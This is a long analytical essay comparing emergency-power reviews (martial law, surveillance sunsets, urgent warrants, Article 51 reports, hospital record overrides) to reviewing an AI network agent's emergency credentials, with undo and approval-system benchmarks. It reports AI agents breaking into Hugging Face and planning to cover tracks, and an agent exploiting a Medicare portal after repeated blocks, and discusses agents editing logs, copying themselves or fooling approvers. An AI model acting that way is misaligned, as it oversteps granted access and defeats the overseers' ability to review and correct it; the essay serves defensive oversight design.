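On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, saying that he had to protect South Korea from communist forces and "anti-state" elements. A military decree banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and soldiers went to the Assembly's building. Some members climbed the fence to get in. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. Eighteen of them were from Yoon's own party. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after he had declared it.

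Judging Yoon's reasons took much longer. The Assembly impeached him on December 14, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. It found that the country had faced no crisis that could justify martial law. It also rejected his explanation that he had only meant to warn the public about the opposition's conduct, because he had sent troops to obstruct the legislature. In January 2026 the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, was sentenced to 23 years in prison. In February a trial court in Seoul convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. His former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, received 30 years. These were trial sentences, and appeals followed.

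The Assembly ended martial law within hours, without having to know why President Yoon had declared it. The courts took four months to rule on his justification and fourteen to convict him. If ending martial law had required a finding of bad faith, the soldiers would have stayed in place until spring.

Martial law in South Korea has no expiry date and continues until someone ends it, just as an American emergency does between renewals. But the South Korean legislature can end it by a simple majority, and the president cannot veto that decision. Congress had the same power over American emergencies before *Chadha*.

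One night is weak evidence, however. The opposition already held a majority, the capital's politicians lived close enough to reach the building, and many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders. If the troops had sealed the chamber an hour earlier, the same constitutional rule might have had no effect.

### A surveillance power with an expiry date

A stronger kind of sunset clause makes the legislature, rather than the holder of the power, responsible for renewal. Congress applied one to surveillance in Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks and widened the government's power to demand business records in terrorism investigations. Congress set the section to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed or extended it repeatedly over the following decade.

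For much of that time, the National Security Agency used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The program was secret, and many members who voted for renewal did not know about it. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, exposed the program in 2013. The power next came up for renewal in 2015, and it lapsed for a day because the Senate could not agree in time. Congress then renewed it until 2019 but ended the bulk collection. The latest renewal was a three-month extension to March 15, 2020. The two houses could not agree on what should follow, and the expanded power expired, except for investigations already under way.

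The expiry dates eventually worked, but it took more than 18 years and a leak. The early reviews failed because the reviewers did not know how the government was using the power. An expiry date forces a vote, but it can't supply the record needed for an informed one.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008, has proved more durable. It lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants, including messages they exchange with Americans. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant before officials search the collection for Americans' messages failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. Opponents won narrower limits on FBI searches and a two-year term, shorter than earlier ones. When that term ran out in April 2026, members again could not agree on a long renewal,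 and Congress passed a brief extension.

Supporters of Section 702 would argue that Congress keeps renewing it because it works, and the voting record can't rule that out. The deadlines have at least given opponents bargaining leverage that opponents of the Iran emergency have lacked.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed making each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last. Under his plan in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the president could act alone for a week or two while Congress considered the matter. A simple majority in both houses could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two months would take 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman expected fear to produce large majorities just after an attack and wanted the powers to end as agreement faded. South Africa's constitution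 has a milder version, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority of the lower house and later ones need 60%.

The votes described above give a rough idea of what his rule would do. The border-wall emergency would have failed at the first step, because majorities in both houses opposed it. It needed only a different default, with no rising majorities at all. The five sanctions emergencies of 2023 might have passed even the last step in the House, where over 92% of those voting wanted to keep each one. (A vote against ending an emergency is not quite a vote to continue it, but it's the nearest thing available.)

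Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal matters when support starts high and then declines. The House passed the Patriot Act in 2001 by 357 to 66, or 84%. In December 2005 it approved a bill renewing the act's expiring powers by 251 to 174, or 59%. Ackerman did not design his proposal for ordinary surveillance statutes, but he had this kind of decline in mind.

Critics of Ackerman's proposal object that once renewal requires an 80% vote, 21 senators could end an emergency that the other 79 still thought necessary, or demand unrelated favours in exchange for their votes. His defenders can answer that a danger lasting eight months is no longer a surprise, and that Congress has had time to pass an ordinary law to address it.

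The objection that a government can restart the approval process by declaring a new emergency is harder to answer. The Russian uranium case shows how easily a president can replace one emergency with another on the same subject. A government can also use a different law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Africa declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of a state of emergency under its constitution. The statute let a minister extend the state of disaster a month at a time, and it lasted two years without the 60% vote needed for repeated extensions of a state of emergency.

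The rule would also need protection from the majority it is meant to bind. If it were an ordinary statute, a later Congress that found it inconvenient could repeal it, or could suspend the procedure as the House has done with the six-month reviews.

David Cole, replying in the same journal, rejected a more basic part of Ackerman's plan, which would have allowed the government to detain people for a limited time without the usual grounds for suspicion. Cole thought this wrong however many legislators voted for it. He also trusted judges more than Ackerman did. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected to setting up any separate constitutional regime for emergencies.

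### Which default restrains power better?

It is tempting to sort these arrangements into powers that continue unless someone ends them and powers that end unless someone renews them. The American emergency belongs in both groups, since it ends each year unless the president renews it and continues each year unless Congress stops it. The more useful question is who has to act, and how hard that is:

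| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency, annual expiry | It ends | The president, by publishing a notice |
| US emergency, review by Congress since 1985 | It continues | Both houses, with two-thirds in each if the president objects |
| US emergency, review by Congress before *Chadha* | It continues | Majorities in both houses |
| South Korean martial law | It continues | A majority of all Assembly members |
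| Sections 215 and 702 | It ends | Congress, by passing a new law |
| Ackerman's proposal | It ends | Both houses, by a growing majority |

An expiry date does very little to restrain a power that its holder can renew with a page of text. The American record supports this well, because over about fifty years renewal became routine under every president, Republican or Democratic. The record gives much weaker support to the claim that Congress would have ended these emergencies if forced to vote, and the votes of 2023 suggest it would not have.

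Pennsylvania offers a more direct comparison because it changed its default while emergencies were in force. Its governor could renew a disaster declaration every 90 days. In 2020 the legislature voted to end the COVID-19 emergency, but the state's supreme court held, much as in *Chadha*, that the resolution had to go to the governor. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one earlier without the governor's consent. Within weeks the legislature ended most of the COVID-19 emergency. That August an emergency over opioid overdoses, which the governor had renewed since 2018, expired because the legislature did not extend it.

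The change of default clearly changed the outcome there, but it may not have improved it. Republicans controlled the legislature and the governor was a Democrat, so the result may reflect party conflict as much as careful review, and people were still dying of overdoses when the opioid emergency expired. A power that ends by default will sometimes end when it is still needed. Section 215 and the opioid declaration expired because the people in charge of renewing them did not agree or did not act. That is no more a judgment on the merits than the silent renewal of the Iran emergency.

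Whether an emergency power should lapse or continue when the legislature does nothing depends on which outcome would do more harm. A power to keep soldiers in the streets should expire unless the legislature renews it. With a power to freeze bank accounts, carelessly keeping an account frozen for another year may do less harm than releasing it by accident.

### From presidents to AI agents

Some of this applies to the network agent. A 20-minute lease that the agent can renew by restating its claim is like an American emergency, because whoever holds the power can also extend it. Software could renew the lease all night without anyone reading the reasons. A different person or program has to decide whether to renew it, and has to see how the agent used the previous lease.

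In other respects the company is in a better position than Congress. The agent has no constitutional veto. An administrator who can reach the system can revoke the agent's credentials without needing a majority, and the company can change the rules overnight. The company also doesn't depend on the agent the way legislators may depend on a president for their budget or their party's nomination. The failures that came from *Chadha* and from party loyalty have no close equivalent here unless the agent gains control over the means of revoking its own access, which would give it a kind of veto.

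An AI agent also lacks the restraints on a head of government. Presidents face voters, and Yoon faced a court that could imprison him. His plan also needed soldiers, who could hesitate, whereas the agent's commands go to programs that carry them out at once. American presidents took nearly 47 years to make 91 emergency declarations, and a busy agent might make as many requests in a night, so reviewers could give each one much less attention.

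The historical cases are also weakest as a guide to judging an AI agent's sincerity. Trump said publicly that he did not need the border emergency, and the Constitutional Court could compare Yoon's explanation with the orders he gave to the army. Both men had familiar human motives and acted in front of witnesses who could testify. An agent may leave a far more complete log, but investigators may still have less idea of what it wanted.

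## What happens when each emergency act is reviewed on its own?

Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress reviews an emergency as a whole, if it reviews it at all. Other reviews cover a single act. Officials who start emergency surveillance, states that use force in self-defence, and doctors who override the locks on a patient's record all act first and then have to account for that act. The network agent would be in a similar position at nine in the morning, when the company asks how it used one power that night.

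### Emergency surveillance in the United States

The American government normally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before it listens to the communications of a suspected foreign agent inside the country. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the surveillance first. govinfo's *Issuance of order*, the official text of the provision, requires the Attorney General to reasonably determine that the surveillance cannot wait for an order and that the facts would support one. The Attorney General or a delegate must tell a judge of the court at the time, and a full application must follow within seven days.

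The surveillance must stop when it has produced the information sought, when the judge refuses the application, or when seven days have passed without an order, whichever comes first. It therefore ends by default if the judge does not act. Congress has extended the deadline twice, from 24 hours to 72 in 2001 and to seven days in 2008.

The judge does not have to decide whether there was an emergency. Most of the findings the statute requires are about the target, such as probable cause to believe that the person is an agent of a foreign power and is using the phone or account to be monitored. An Attorney General who invented the urgency but chose a target the court would have approved could pass this review. The review is better at catching an official who used an emergency to watch someone the government had no grounds to watch, which is probably the worse abuse.

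If the judge refuses, the government cannot use what it heard, or evidence derived from it, in any trial, hearing or other official proceeding. Federal officers also cannot use or disclose information about Americans in any other way without the person's consent. The Attorney General can make an exception if the information indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm.

These rules have gaps. The wider ban on use covers only Americans, so what officers learned about a foreigner can still guide their work outside formal proceedings. Analysts can't forget a conversation they have heard. The Attorney General, who authorised the surveillance, also assesses whether officials are obeying the ban.

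The public figures do not show how often emergency authorisations fail this review. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 352 applications of all kinds to the court in 2024, of which the judges denied 15 in part and none in full. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives two sets of figures for 2025. The government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and the court modified the proposed orders in eight, or about 3%. But the government usually shows the court a draft a week ahead, and it rewrites or drops drafts that the judges won't accept. The count based on drafts, which also covers physical searches, is 257 proposals. The court modified 82 of these, denied 15 in part and refused three, which together make up 39%.

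Neither count separately lists the applications that followed an emergency authorisation. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) does report emergency approvals for one lesser power, the use of devices that record which numbers a phone contacts but not what anyone says. The Attorney General approved no emergency use of these devices in the second half of 2024.

### Urgent warrants in the United Kingdom

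British law sets a stricter deadline but allows more flexibility in the consequences. An interception warrant normally needs approval from a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, before it takes effect. In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant first and then inform a commissioner. Examples of urgency in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) report for 2017, when an earlier legal regime still applied, included a threat to someone's life within 24 hours and a large shipment of drugs due within the same period.

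Under *Lawful interception of communications*, the relevant part of the 2016 statute, the commissioner must rule on a warrant by the end of the third working day after it was issued. A warrant issued on a Friday can therefore run until the following Wednesday without independent review. In 2020 the government temporarily extended the limit to nine working days because of the pandemic.

If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the minister cannot renew it. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016) then requires the agency to stop what it is doing under the warrant as soon as reasonably practicable. After considering arguments from the minister and the agency, the commissioner may order the agency to destroy the material it collected or let it keep some under conditions. The minister can ask the head of the office to reconsider the decision about the material, but not the refusal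 itself.

Everything the agency did before the warrant ended remains lawful. This rule protects officers who acted in good faith on a warrant that looked valid. Because it does not distinguish a weak case from a dishonest one, it would equally protect a minister's staff if the minister's reason had been a pretext.

Stopping an operation can require more of the same activity. When the refused warrant allowed officers to hack a device, the commissioner may authorise further interference to end the operation, according to *Failure to approve warrant issued in urgent case*. Officers might need to get back into a phone to remove their software. A company would have the same difficulty if it revoked the network agent's authority while the agent was halfway through replacing keys. Someone, preferably not the agent, would have to finish or reverse the job.

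Urgent warrants are routine. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* records 264 urgent authorisations among 3,058 for targeted interception, and 565 among 3,028 for targeted hacking. Commissioners refused one interception application and eight hacking applications that year. The figures don't show how many of those nine were urgent, but even if all of them were, commissioners refused only about one urgent case in ninety.

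That rate understates their influence, because they can ask for more information before deciding. They sought clarification from outside the office in 93 cases in 2024, and in most of those the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request so that it could be approved. For an urgent warrant, though, any revision comes after the surveillance has begun.

### Reporting self-defence to the Security Council

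Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack without asking anyone first. The state must then report its measures "immediately" to the UN Security Council, and may continue them only until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain international peace and security. The article doesn't give a deadline in days, specify what the report must contain, or set a penalty for failing to report.

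The International Court of Justice took such a failure to report into account in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. It justified its conduct as collective self-defence, meaning the defence of another state. It said it was defending El Salvador, and accused Nicaragua of supplying rebels there. It had not reported any of this to the Security Council under Article 51.

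The Court could not rule that the United States had broken the Charter, because an American reservation excluded claims under such multilateral treaties from the case. It instead applied customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. Customary law does not require states to report to the Security Council.

So the Court treated the missing report as evidence. A government that thinks it is acting under Article 51 can be expected to follow the article's reporting procedure, so a failure to report may indicate whether it "was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence". The United States could not easily object, because its own diplomats had argued in the Council's 1980 debate on Afghanistan that failing to report contradicted a claim of collective self-defence.

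This evidence did not decide the case. The Court also found that supplying weapons to rebels was not an armed attack, and that the main rebel offensive in El Salvador had failed months before the American operations began. It rejected the claim of self-defence by 12 votes to 3. Judge Stephen Schwebel, an American who dissented, regarded reporting as procedural and argued that a state cannot lose its right to defend itself by failing to report. A government that fully believes in a threat may also stay silent because it is answering covert attacks covertly and does not want to announce its response.

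James Green, a British international lawyer, studied the practice in *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (2015). He too treats the duty to report as procedural, so a state that fails to report breaches the Charter, but that failure alone does not make its use of force unlawful. Compliance was inconsistent during the Cold War and has improved since. Governments use their letters to put a legal case on record as well as to inform the Council.

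Better compliance makes a report weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose that 80% of states with a sincere claim report and only 20% of those with a pretext do. A report then multiplies the odds of sincerity by four. Once every foreign ministry knows that courts notice silence, the figures might be 95% and 90%, and a report hardly changes the odds at all. Silence still tells the reviewer something, since 5% of sincere states and 10% of pretextual ones would now fail to report, which doubles the odds of a pretext. (The percentages are invented; nobody can measure the real ones.)

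Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows how little a promptly filed report can prove. On February 24, 2022, the day the full-scale invasion began, Russia sent the UN Security Council the text of Vladimir Putin's speech and invoked Article 51, the self-defense provision of the UN Charter. The next day it vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion. An AI agent that learns that reviewers expect a punctual, well-formatted justification could satisfy them just as easily.

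A report can still be useful because it commits the state to a version of events. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, officials in Washington said that he had been planning imminent attacks. The government's letter to the Security Council five days later relied mainly on attacks that had already happened. The difference doesn't prove dishonesty, but critics could compare the two accounts only because the government had written one down for the Council. A company could likewise compare what the network agent told the administrator at three o'clock with what it told other programs.

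The Council rarely rules on whether a claim of self-defence was valid. It did in June 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and reported the attack the next day as self-defence. Within two weeks the Council unanimously condemned the attack, but it imposed no sanctions, and the reactor had already been destroyed. When a permanent member is involved, the Council may be unable to pass even a condemnation. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the *Nicaragua* judgment.

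### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals have a stronger reason than most organisations to let people override access rules, because a doctor who can't see a patient's allergies may give the wrong drug. They also have far more overrides to review.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), by Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg, examined the record system of eight hospitals in central Norway. The system gave staff regular access according to their role and department, but anyone who needed another record could open it by choosing a reason from a list or typing one in. The system logged this access so that someone could audit it.

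In a single month, staff used the exception to open the records of 54% of about 99,000 patients. About 43% of roughly 12,000 users invoked it, leaving nearly 300,000 log entries. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that staff used it too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. Many of the reasons staff gave were standard phrases from which an auditor could learn almost nothing, and Røstad and Edsberg judged that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible.

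Reviewing a month's 300,000 entries at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, or about 31 people working full time. A minute would rarely be enough to find out whether a nurse had a good reason to open a file. Povey's optimistic access control assumed that users would rarely need the override, but these hospitals had built it into daily work.

Sampling does not solve the problem when misuse is rare. Suppose that 300 of the 300,000 entries are snooping. An auditor who examines 1,000 at random will come across one on average, and may not recognise it. If the hospital gave staff ordinary permission for the tasks behind 90% of the overrides, a sample of the same size from the remaining 30,000 would contain ten on average. Røstad and Edsberg saw the log as a starting point for this kind of change. But staff would then hold more permanent access, which some will abuse without having to give a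 reason.

Software can do part of the sorting. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) searched a hospital's data for facts that could explain each access, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the file. They could explain over 94% of accesses in data from the University of Michigan Health System. If the same share applied to the Norwegian overrides, about 18,000 a month would remain, which is still too many to review individually, and overrides may well be harder to explain than ordinary accesses. An appointment also shows only that the doctor could have had a good reason to open the file, since the patient might be a neighbour the doctor was curious about.

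Reviews find more when someone already knows where to look. In 2018 the Haga Hospital in The Hague discovered that employees had opened the record of a Dutch television personality without needing to, and it gave 85 of them formal warnings. Snooping on a less famous patient would probably have gone unnoticed. The Dutch data protection authority fined the hospital €460,000, partly because it had not checked its logs regularly enough, though a court later reduced the fine. The case concerned access to records in general, not only emergency overrides.

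A newer approach requires evidence of the emergency itself. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, Muslim and Grégoire (2026) propose that a clinician's emergency request include biometric proof of the patient's identity and live readings such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. The system infers the patient's condition from these readings and releases a short brief relevant to it instead of the full record. In simulations, the brief left out most of the irrelevant material and kept the essential information. Muslim and Grégoire have not reported results from a working hospital, and the system might miss an emergency that leaves vital signs normal.

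This design would make it harder to get each override with a false story and would limit what the person gains from it. The network agent's request could be handled similarly if the readings came from sensors the agent cannot alter, such as the login server's record of the two countries. That would help confirm that there was an intruder, but it wouldn't show why the agent wanted the power.

### Why some of these reviews have more force

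The four systems differ on volume, deadline, independence and what a failed review takes away:

| | Cases to review | Deadline | Reviewer | What the actor loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency surveillance | Emergency total not public | Ends after 7 days without an order | Judge | Most uses of the information |
| UK urgent warrants | 829 for two main powers in 2024 | Third working day | Judicial commissioner | The warrant, and the material if the commissioner orders it destroyed |
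| Article 51 reports | Few enough to read one by one | None | Security Council, with five vetoes | Nothing automatically |
| Norwegian hospital overrides | Nearly 300,000 a month | None | Hospital staff | Nothing already learned |

The number of cases matters most, because reviewers who don't have time to read them can't use their other powers. British commissioners considered about 7,900 applications and requests of all kinds in 2024. Since October of that year, there have been 13 commissioners each working 80 days a year for the office, down from 15 working 90. With the 2024 caseload, each would have to consider an average of seven or eight cases per working day, along with their other duties. This leaves time to read each case, but probably not to reconstruct an operation from its raw records.

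The number of emergency claims depends largely on how many people can make them. In the United States, only the Attorney General and a few senior deputies can authorize emergency surveillance, so someone with a reputation to protect has to sign for each case. In Norway, thousands of hospital staff could open a patient record by picking a phrase from a menu. A software agent is closer to the hospital staff, because it can produce a fluent justification with almost no effort. A company could limit each day's emergency grants to the number its reviewers can read, but an attacker could then use up the limit with minor alarms before starting the real intrusion.

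A review deadline needs a rule for what happens if it is missed. American surveillance stops if the seven days pass without an order, and an urgent British warrant lapses after five working days unless someone renews it. In the hospitals, nothing happens if no one reads a log entry. A company that gives its reviewers until noon, but lets the agent keep its new credentials if they miss that deadline, has given the agent those credentials indefinitely.

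Independent review helps only if the actor under review can't block the result. The judges in *Nicaragua* were independent, but the United States could still veto a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The American surveillance court can end an operation by itself, but it depends on the Attorney General to police what happens to the information afterward.

Reviewers can take back what the actor gained without proving bad faith, which they would need to prove to punish the actor. When a surveillance application is refused, the government mostly cannot use the information, whether the Attorney General was lying or merely wrong. Whenever a grant fails review, the company could likewise cancel every key the agent issued, close the sessions it opened and delete the copies it made. This would deny lasting access to an agent that wanted it, and do little harm to an honest one. The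 method fails where the gain is knowledge, as with the nurse who has read a neighbour's file, or where the act cannot be reversed, as with the reactor. American law also allows the government to keep information that indicates a threat to life, even if it had no proper basis for collecting it. A useful discovery may also make reviewers more forgiving of how officials got it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell a review that works from one that approves everything. A refusal rate near 1% could mean that officials bring only good cases because they expect scrutiny, or that commissioners defer to them. A company can test its reviewers more directly by adding a few fabricated grants with known flaws to the queue, such as a claim about the payroll server followed by an attack on the logging machine, and counting how many they catch.

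## What if the damage is done before the review?

A reviewer who decides at nine o'clock that the network agent had a bad reason can cancel its credentials. Whether that is enough depends on what the agent has done since three. Some harm can be undone by returning the system to its earlier state with little effort or expense. Some can only be compensated. If an employee's salary arrives a week late, the company can't undo the delay, but it can pay her overdraft charges and leave her about as well off as before. Other harm can be neither undone nor compensated, as when an employee's new address reaches a violent former partner.

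### What remains after five kinds of misuse

Disconnecting a machine usually does little harm, because an administrator can reconnect it. But the machine does no work while it is offline. If the payroll server is still off when salaries are due at eight, employees are paid late, and the reviewer who arrives an hour later can't reverse that. The company has to compensate the employees instead. In a hospital, where the server might hold records of patients' allergies, six hours offline could kill someone.

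A company can restore deleted data if it has a copy the agent can't reach. If the last backup was made at midnight and the agent deletes the data at 3 a.m., the company loses up to three hours of work. An agent that can also delete the backups has a far more dangerous power, even if the permission system labels both powers "delete".

If the agent sends a password outside the company, an administrator can replace it to prevent further use, but can't undo what a stranger has already read with it. A message is worse because there is nothing to replace. The company can apologise or pay for the consequences, but the recipient still knows what the message contained.

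Copying the agent elsewhere is reversible only while the company knows where every copy is and controls the machines that run them. The company can't delete a copy on a server that someone else rents abroad, and cancelling the original agent's credentials won't stop a copy that has obtained its own.

If the agent can influence the later review, all the other harms get worse. A deleted payroll record can be recovered only if somebody knows it is missing, and an agent that edits the log can hide the deletion. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Jerusalem Post reports that independent investigators found the agents had done "extensive research" on how to cover their tracks. The network agent could gain influence over its review just by replacing the administrators' passwords along with the intruder's. A log the agent can't write to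 would at least preserve the evidence.

### GoEX: undo and damage confinement

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for letting language-model agents act first and checking the results afterward. They argue that people find it much easier to judge what code did than to judge the code by reading it, though they concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Their open-source program, the Gorilla Execution Engine, carries out an agent's actions with two safeguards, undo and damage confinement.

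One of the two ways the program can undo an action is to run an opposite action, such as deleting a Slack message the agent has just sent. The language model proposes the opposite action, and for databases and files the program can first test on a small copy whether it cancels the original. For web services, the program keeps a table of which reversals have worked, aiming for the model to be wrong at most once. Developers who want a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions listed there.

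The other way is to keep the earlier version. A database can keep a change provisional until the user commits it or rolls it back, and Git, a program that tracks versions of files, can do much the same for a folder. This is more reliable but slower, and other users of the database may have to wait until the user decides.

When the agent's motive is in doubt, the second method deserves more trust than the first. Under the first, a language model writes the action, the reversal and sometimes the test, so an agent acting on a pretext could propose a reversal that restores most of the data but leaves one account changed. Restoring a stored earlier version works whatever the agent's motive, provided the agent can't delete that version.

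Damage confinement is for actions that can't be undone. The user decides how much risk to accept and withholds permissions that would exceed it, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues suggest that someone might risk a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank. Their implementation crudely searches the user's request for the name of a service and supplies the credentials for that service only, so a user who wrote "stay away from my bank" might give the agent access to the bank.

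An undo also has to reverse everything that changed. Wang and colleagues found that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Resetting an agent also doesn't reverse what it did elsewhere. If the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" had been reset, it would have had no memory of the change, but the account would still have had the wrong name in the company chat. Wang and colleagues also note that agents restored from a checkpoint can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

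Someone also has to notice the damage before it can be undone. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied "silent failures", in which an action takes effect in the wrong place without an error message. When an agent specified the lines to replace by number, and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. When the agent instead quoted the surrounding text exactly, the edit failed with an error if the text no longer matched, so the agent could try again.

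### Judging effects before or after they take hold

GoEX was a design, with no measurements of how much harm its safeguards prevent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, provide measurements for coding agents, which work by issuing text commands to an operating system. A command's text doesn't always show what the command will do. In one of their examples, the same command for clearing out old build files deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code and its whole history in another, because a file in each project defines what "clean" means. Asking a person to approve each command may not help much, since Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding program.

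The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network switched off, and withholds the output. It condenses the record of the run into a short report of files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, the changes become permanent and the agent gets the output. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

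Wu and colleagues compared this with YoloFS, another group's system, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. Normally, a person then reviews the accumulated changes. Wu and colleagues skipped this review in their experiment and judged the files as the agent left them.

The tests used two sets of tasks. In the 102 dangerous tasks of YoloFS-Ext, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a harmless version that differs only in the tool's code. SABER has 682 tasks with a wider range of harms, including leaked credentials and weakened security settings. In all the results below, the agent ran on the same language model, and each system attempted each task once.

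| System | Program it ran in | YoloFS-Ext: harmed | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | SABER: harmed | SABER: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | SABER's own | 71.6% | 17.6% | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| Caper | SABER's own | 7.8% | 60.8% | 6.7% | 48.6% |
| Caper | Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| YoloFS | Claude Code | 35.3% | 22.5% | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Claude Code's built-in approver | Claude Code | 62.7% | 7.8% | 14.8% | 44.0% |

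Wu and colleagues compare YoloFS, which had 35.3% harm and 22.5% safe completion on YoloFS-Ext, with Caper, which had 7.8% and 60.8%. But the two systems ran in different programs, so it is fairer to compare YoloFS with the version of Caper inside Claude Code. The difference in harm is then slightly larger, but the difference in safe completion shrinks from 38 percentage points to 18.

All the YoloFS-Ext figures in the table are shares of the 102 dangerous tasks, so a task where the agent did no damage but also didn't finish counts in neither column. The tasks are variations on 13 small projects, so they are weaker evidence than 102 unrelated tasks would be. Wu and colleagues measured needless blocking separately, on the 102 harmless twins. Caper blocked one of them in SABER's program and two in Claude Code. The same approver blocked 61.8% of the twins when it had the conversation but no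 report of effects.

The SABER figures cover only the tasks on which every system received a verdict, which may be fewer than 682. YoloFS left 21.2% of these tasks harmed, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all. Wu and colleagues explain that a credential can't be recalled once it is sent. This is plausible, because on SABER's information leaks YoloFS left 23.9% of tasks harmed and Caper in Claude Code 2.2%, while on destruction of data the figures were much closer, at 26.0% and 18.2%. However, the overall difference between YoloFS and no approval is well within sampling error and again compares two programs, so it doesn't show that offering an undo made matters worse. YoloFS also completed more SABER tasks safely than either version of Caper, partly because Caper's agents more often declined a task or stopped to ask the user.

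The experiment changed both when the effects are judged and who judges them. Caper has a separate model judge them before they become permanent, while YoloFS lets the agent that ran the command decide afterward. The detailed results suggest that the choice of judge mattered a great deal. On YoloFS-Ext, only 3 of the 66 runs in which the agent used the undo ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it didn't. The undo seems to have worked well when the agent chose to use it. Wu and colleagues did not test the arrangement closest to retrospective review, in which an independent reviewer sees the effects afterward and controls the undo.

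Caper makes it less necessary to grant capability before review, at least for changes to files. Its median decision takes 3.2 seconds, so a company loses almost nothing by waiting for it. The network agent's defensive powers are harder to handle this way, because a trial run inside a copy of one server can't show whether replacing a credential locks staff out of another system, and it can't disconnect a real intruder. Caper's approver also judges whether the effects fit the task, so it might well approve an action requested on a pretext if its effects look like a reasonable defence. Neither set of tasks included an adversary who tries to fool the approver by detecting the trial, delaying the harm or splitting it across several innocent-looking commands.

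### How review delay sets the loss

Suppose that the network agent can alter 200 payroll records a minute. In 15 minutes it can alter 3,000, and in a day 288,000. If restoring each record costs $5, the harm before review follows directly from the delay. That harm is the H in the earlier comparison of waiting with granting first, so the delay also determines how likely the threat must be before granting first is worthwhile. With a loss from waiting of $100,000, the figures are:

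| Time until the verdict | Records altered | Cost of restoring them | Granting first wins if the threat is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3,000 | $15,000 | 13% |
| 6 hours | 72,000 | $360,000 | 78% |
| 24 hours | 288,000 | $1,440,000 | 94% |

A company that can't review faster can slow the agent down or give it authority for less time. At 10 records a minute, the agent could alter only 3,600 between three o'clock and nine. With a 20-minute lease at the original speed, it could alter 4,000. Those records would stay altered after the lease ended and could go on causing harm. If the agent changed the account numbers for salary payments, an administrator could correct them at no cost at seven. After the transfers at eight, the company would have to pay its staff again and try to recover the money.

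How much a fast review helps depends on the kind of harm. An agent that sends out the password file does most of its damage in the first second, so a verdict after 15 minutes is hardly better than one after a day. To guard against such a leak, the company has to limit what the agent can reach. A fast review could help far more when an agent copies itself. If every copy makes another each half hour, there are two after 30 minutes and 4,096 after six hours.

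### The Medicare portal

A delay can also be far longer than anyone planned. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on June 19, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and found a way to make the server run its commands without an account or password. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

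The defence minister said the portal held aggregate figures on health care use and no patients' medical histories, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). The article also reports the prime minister's complaint that the agent had met several blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer".

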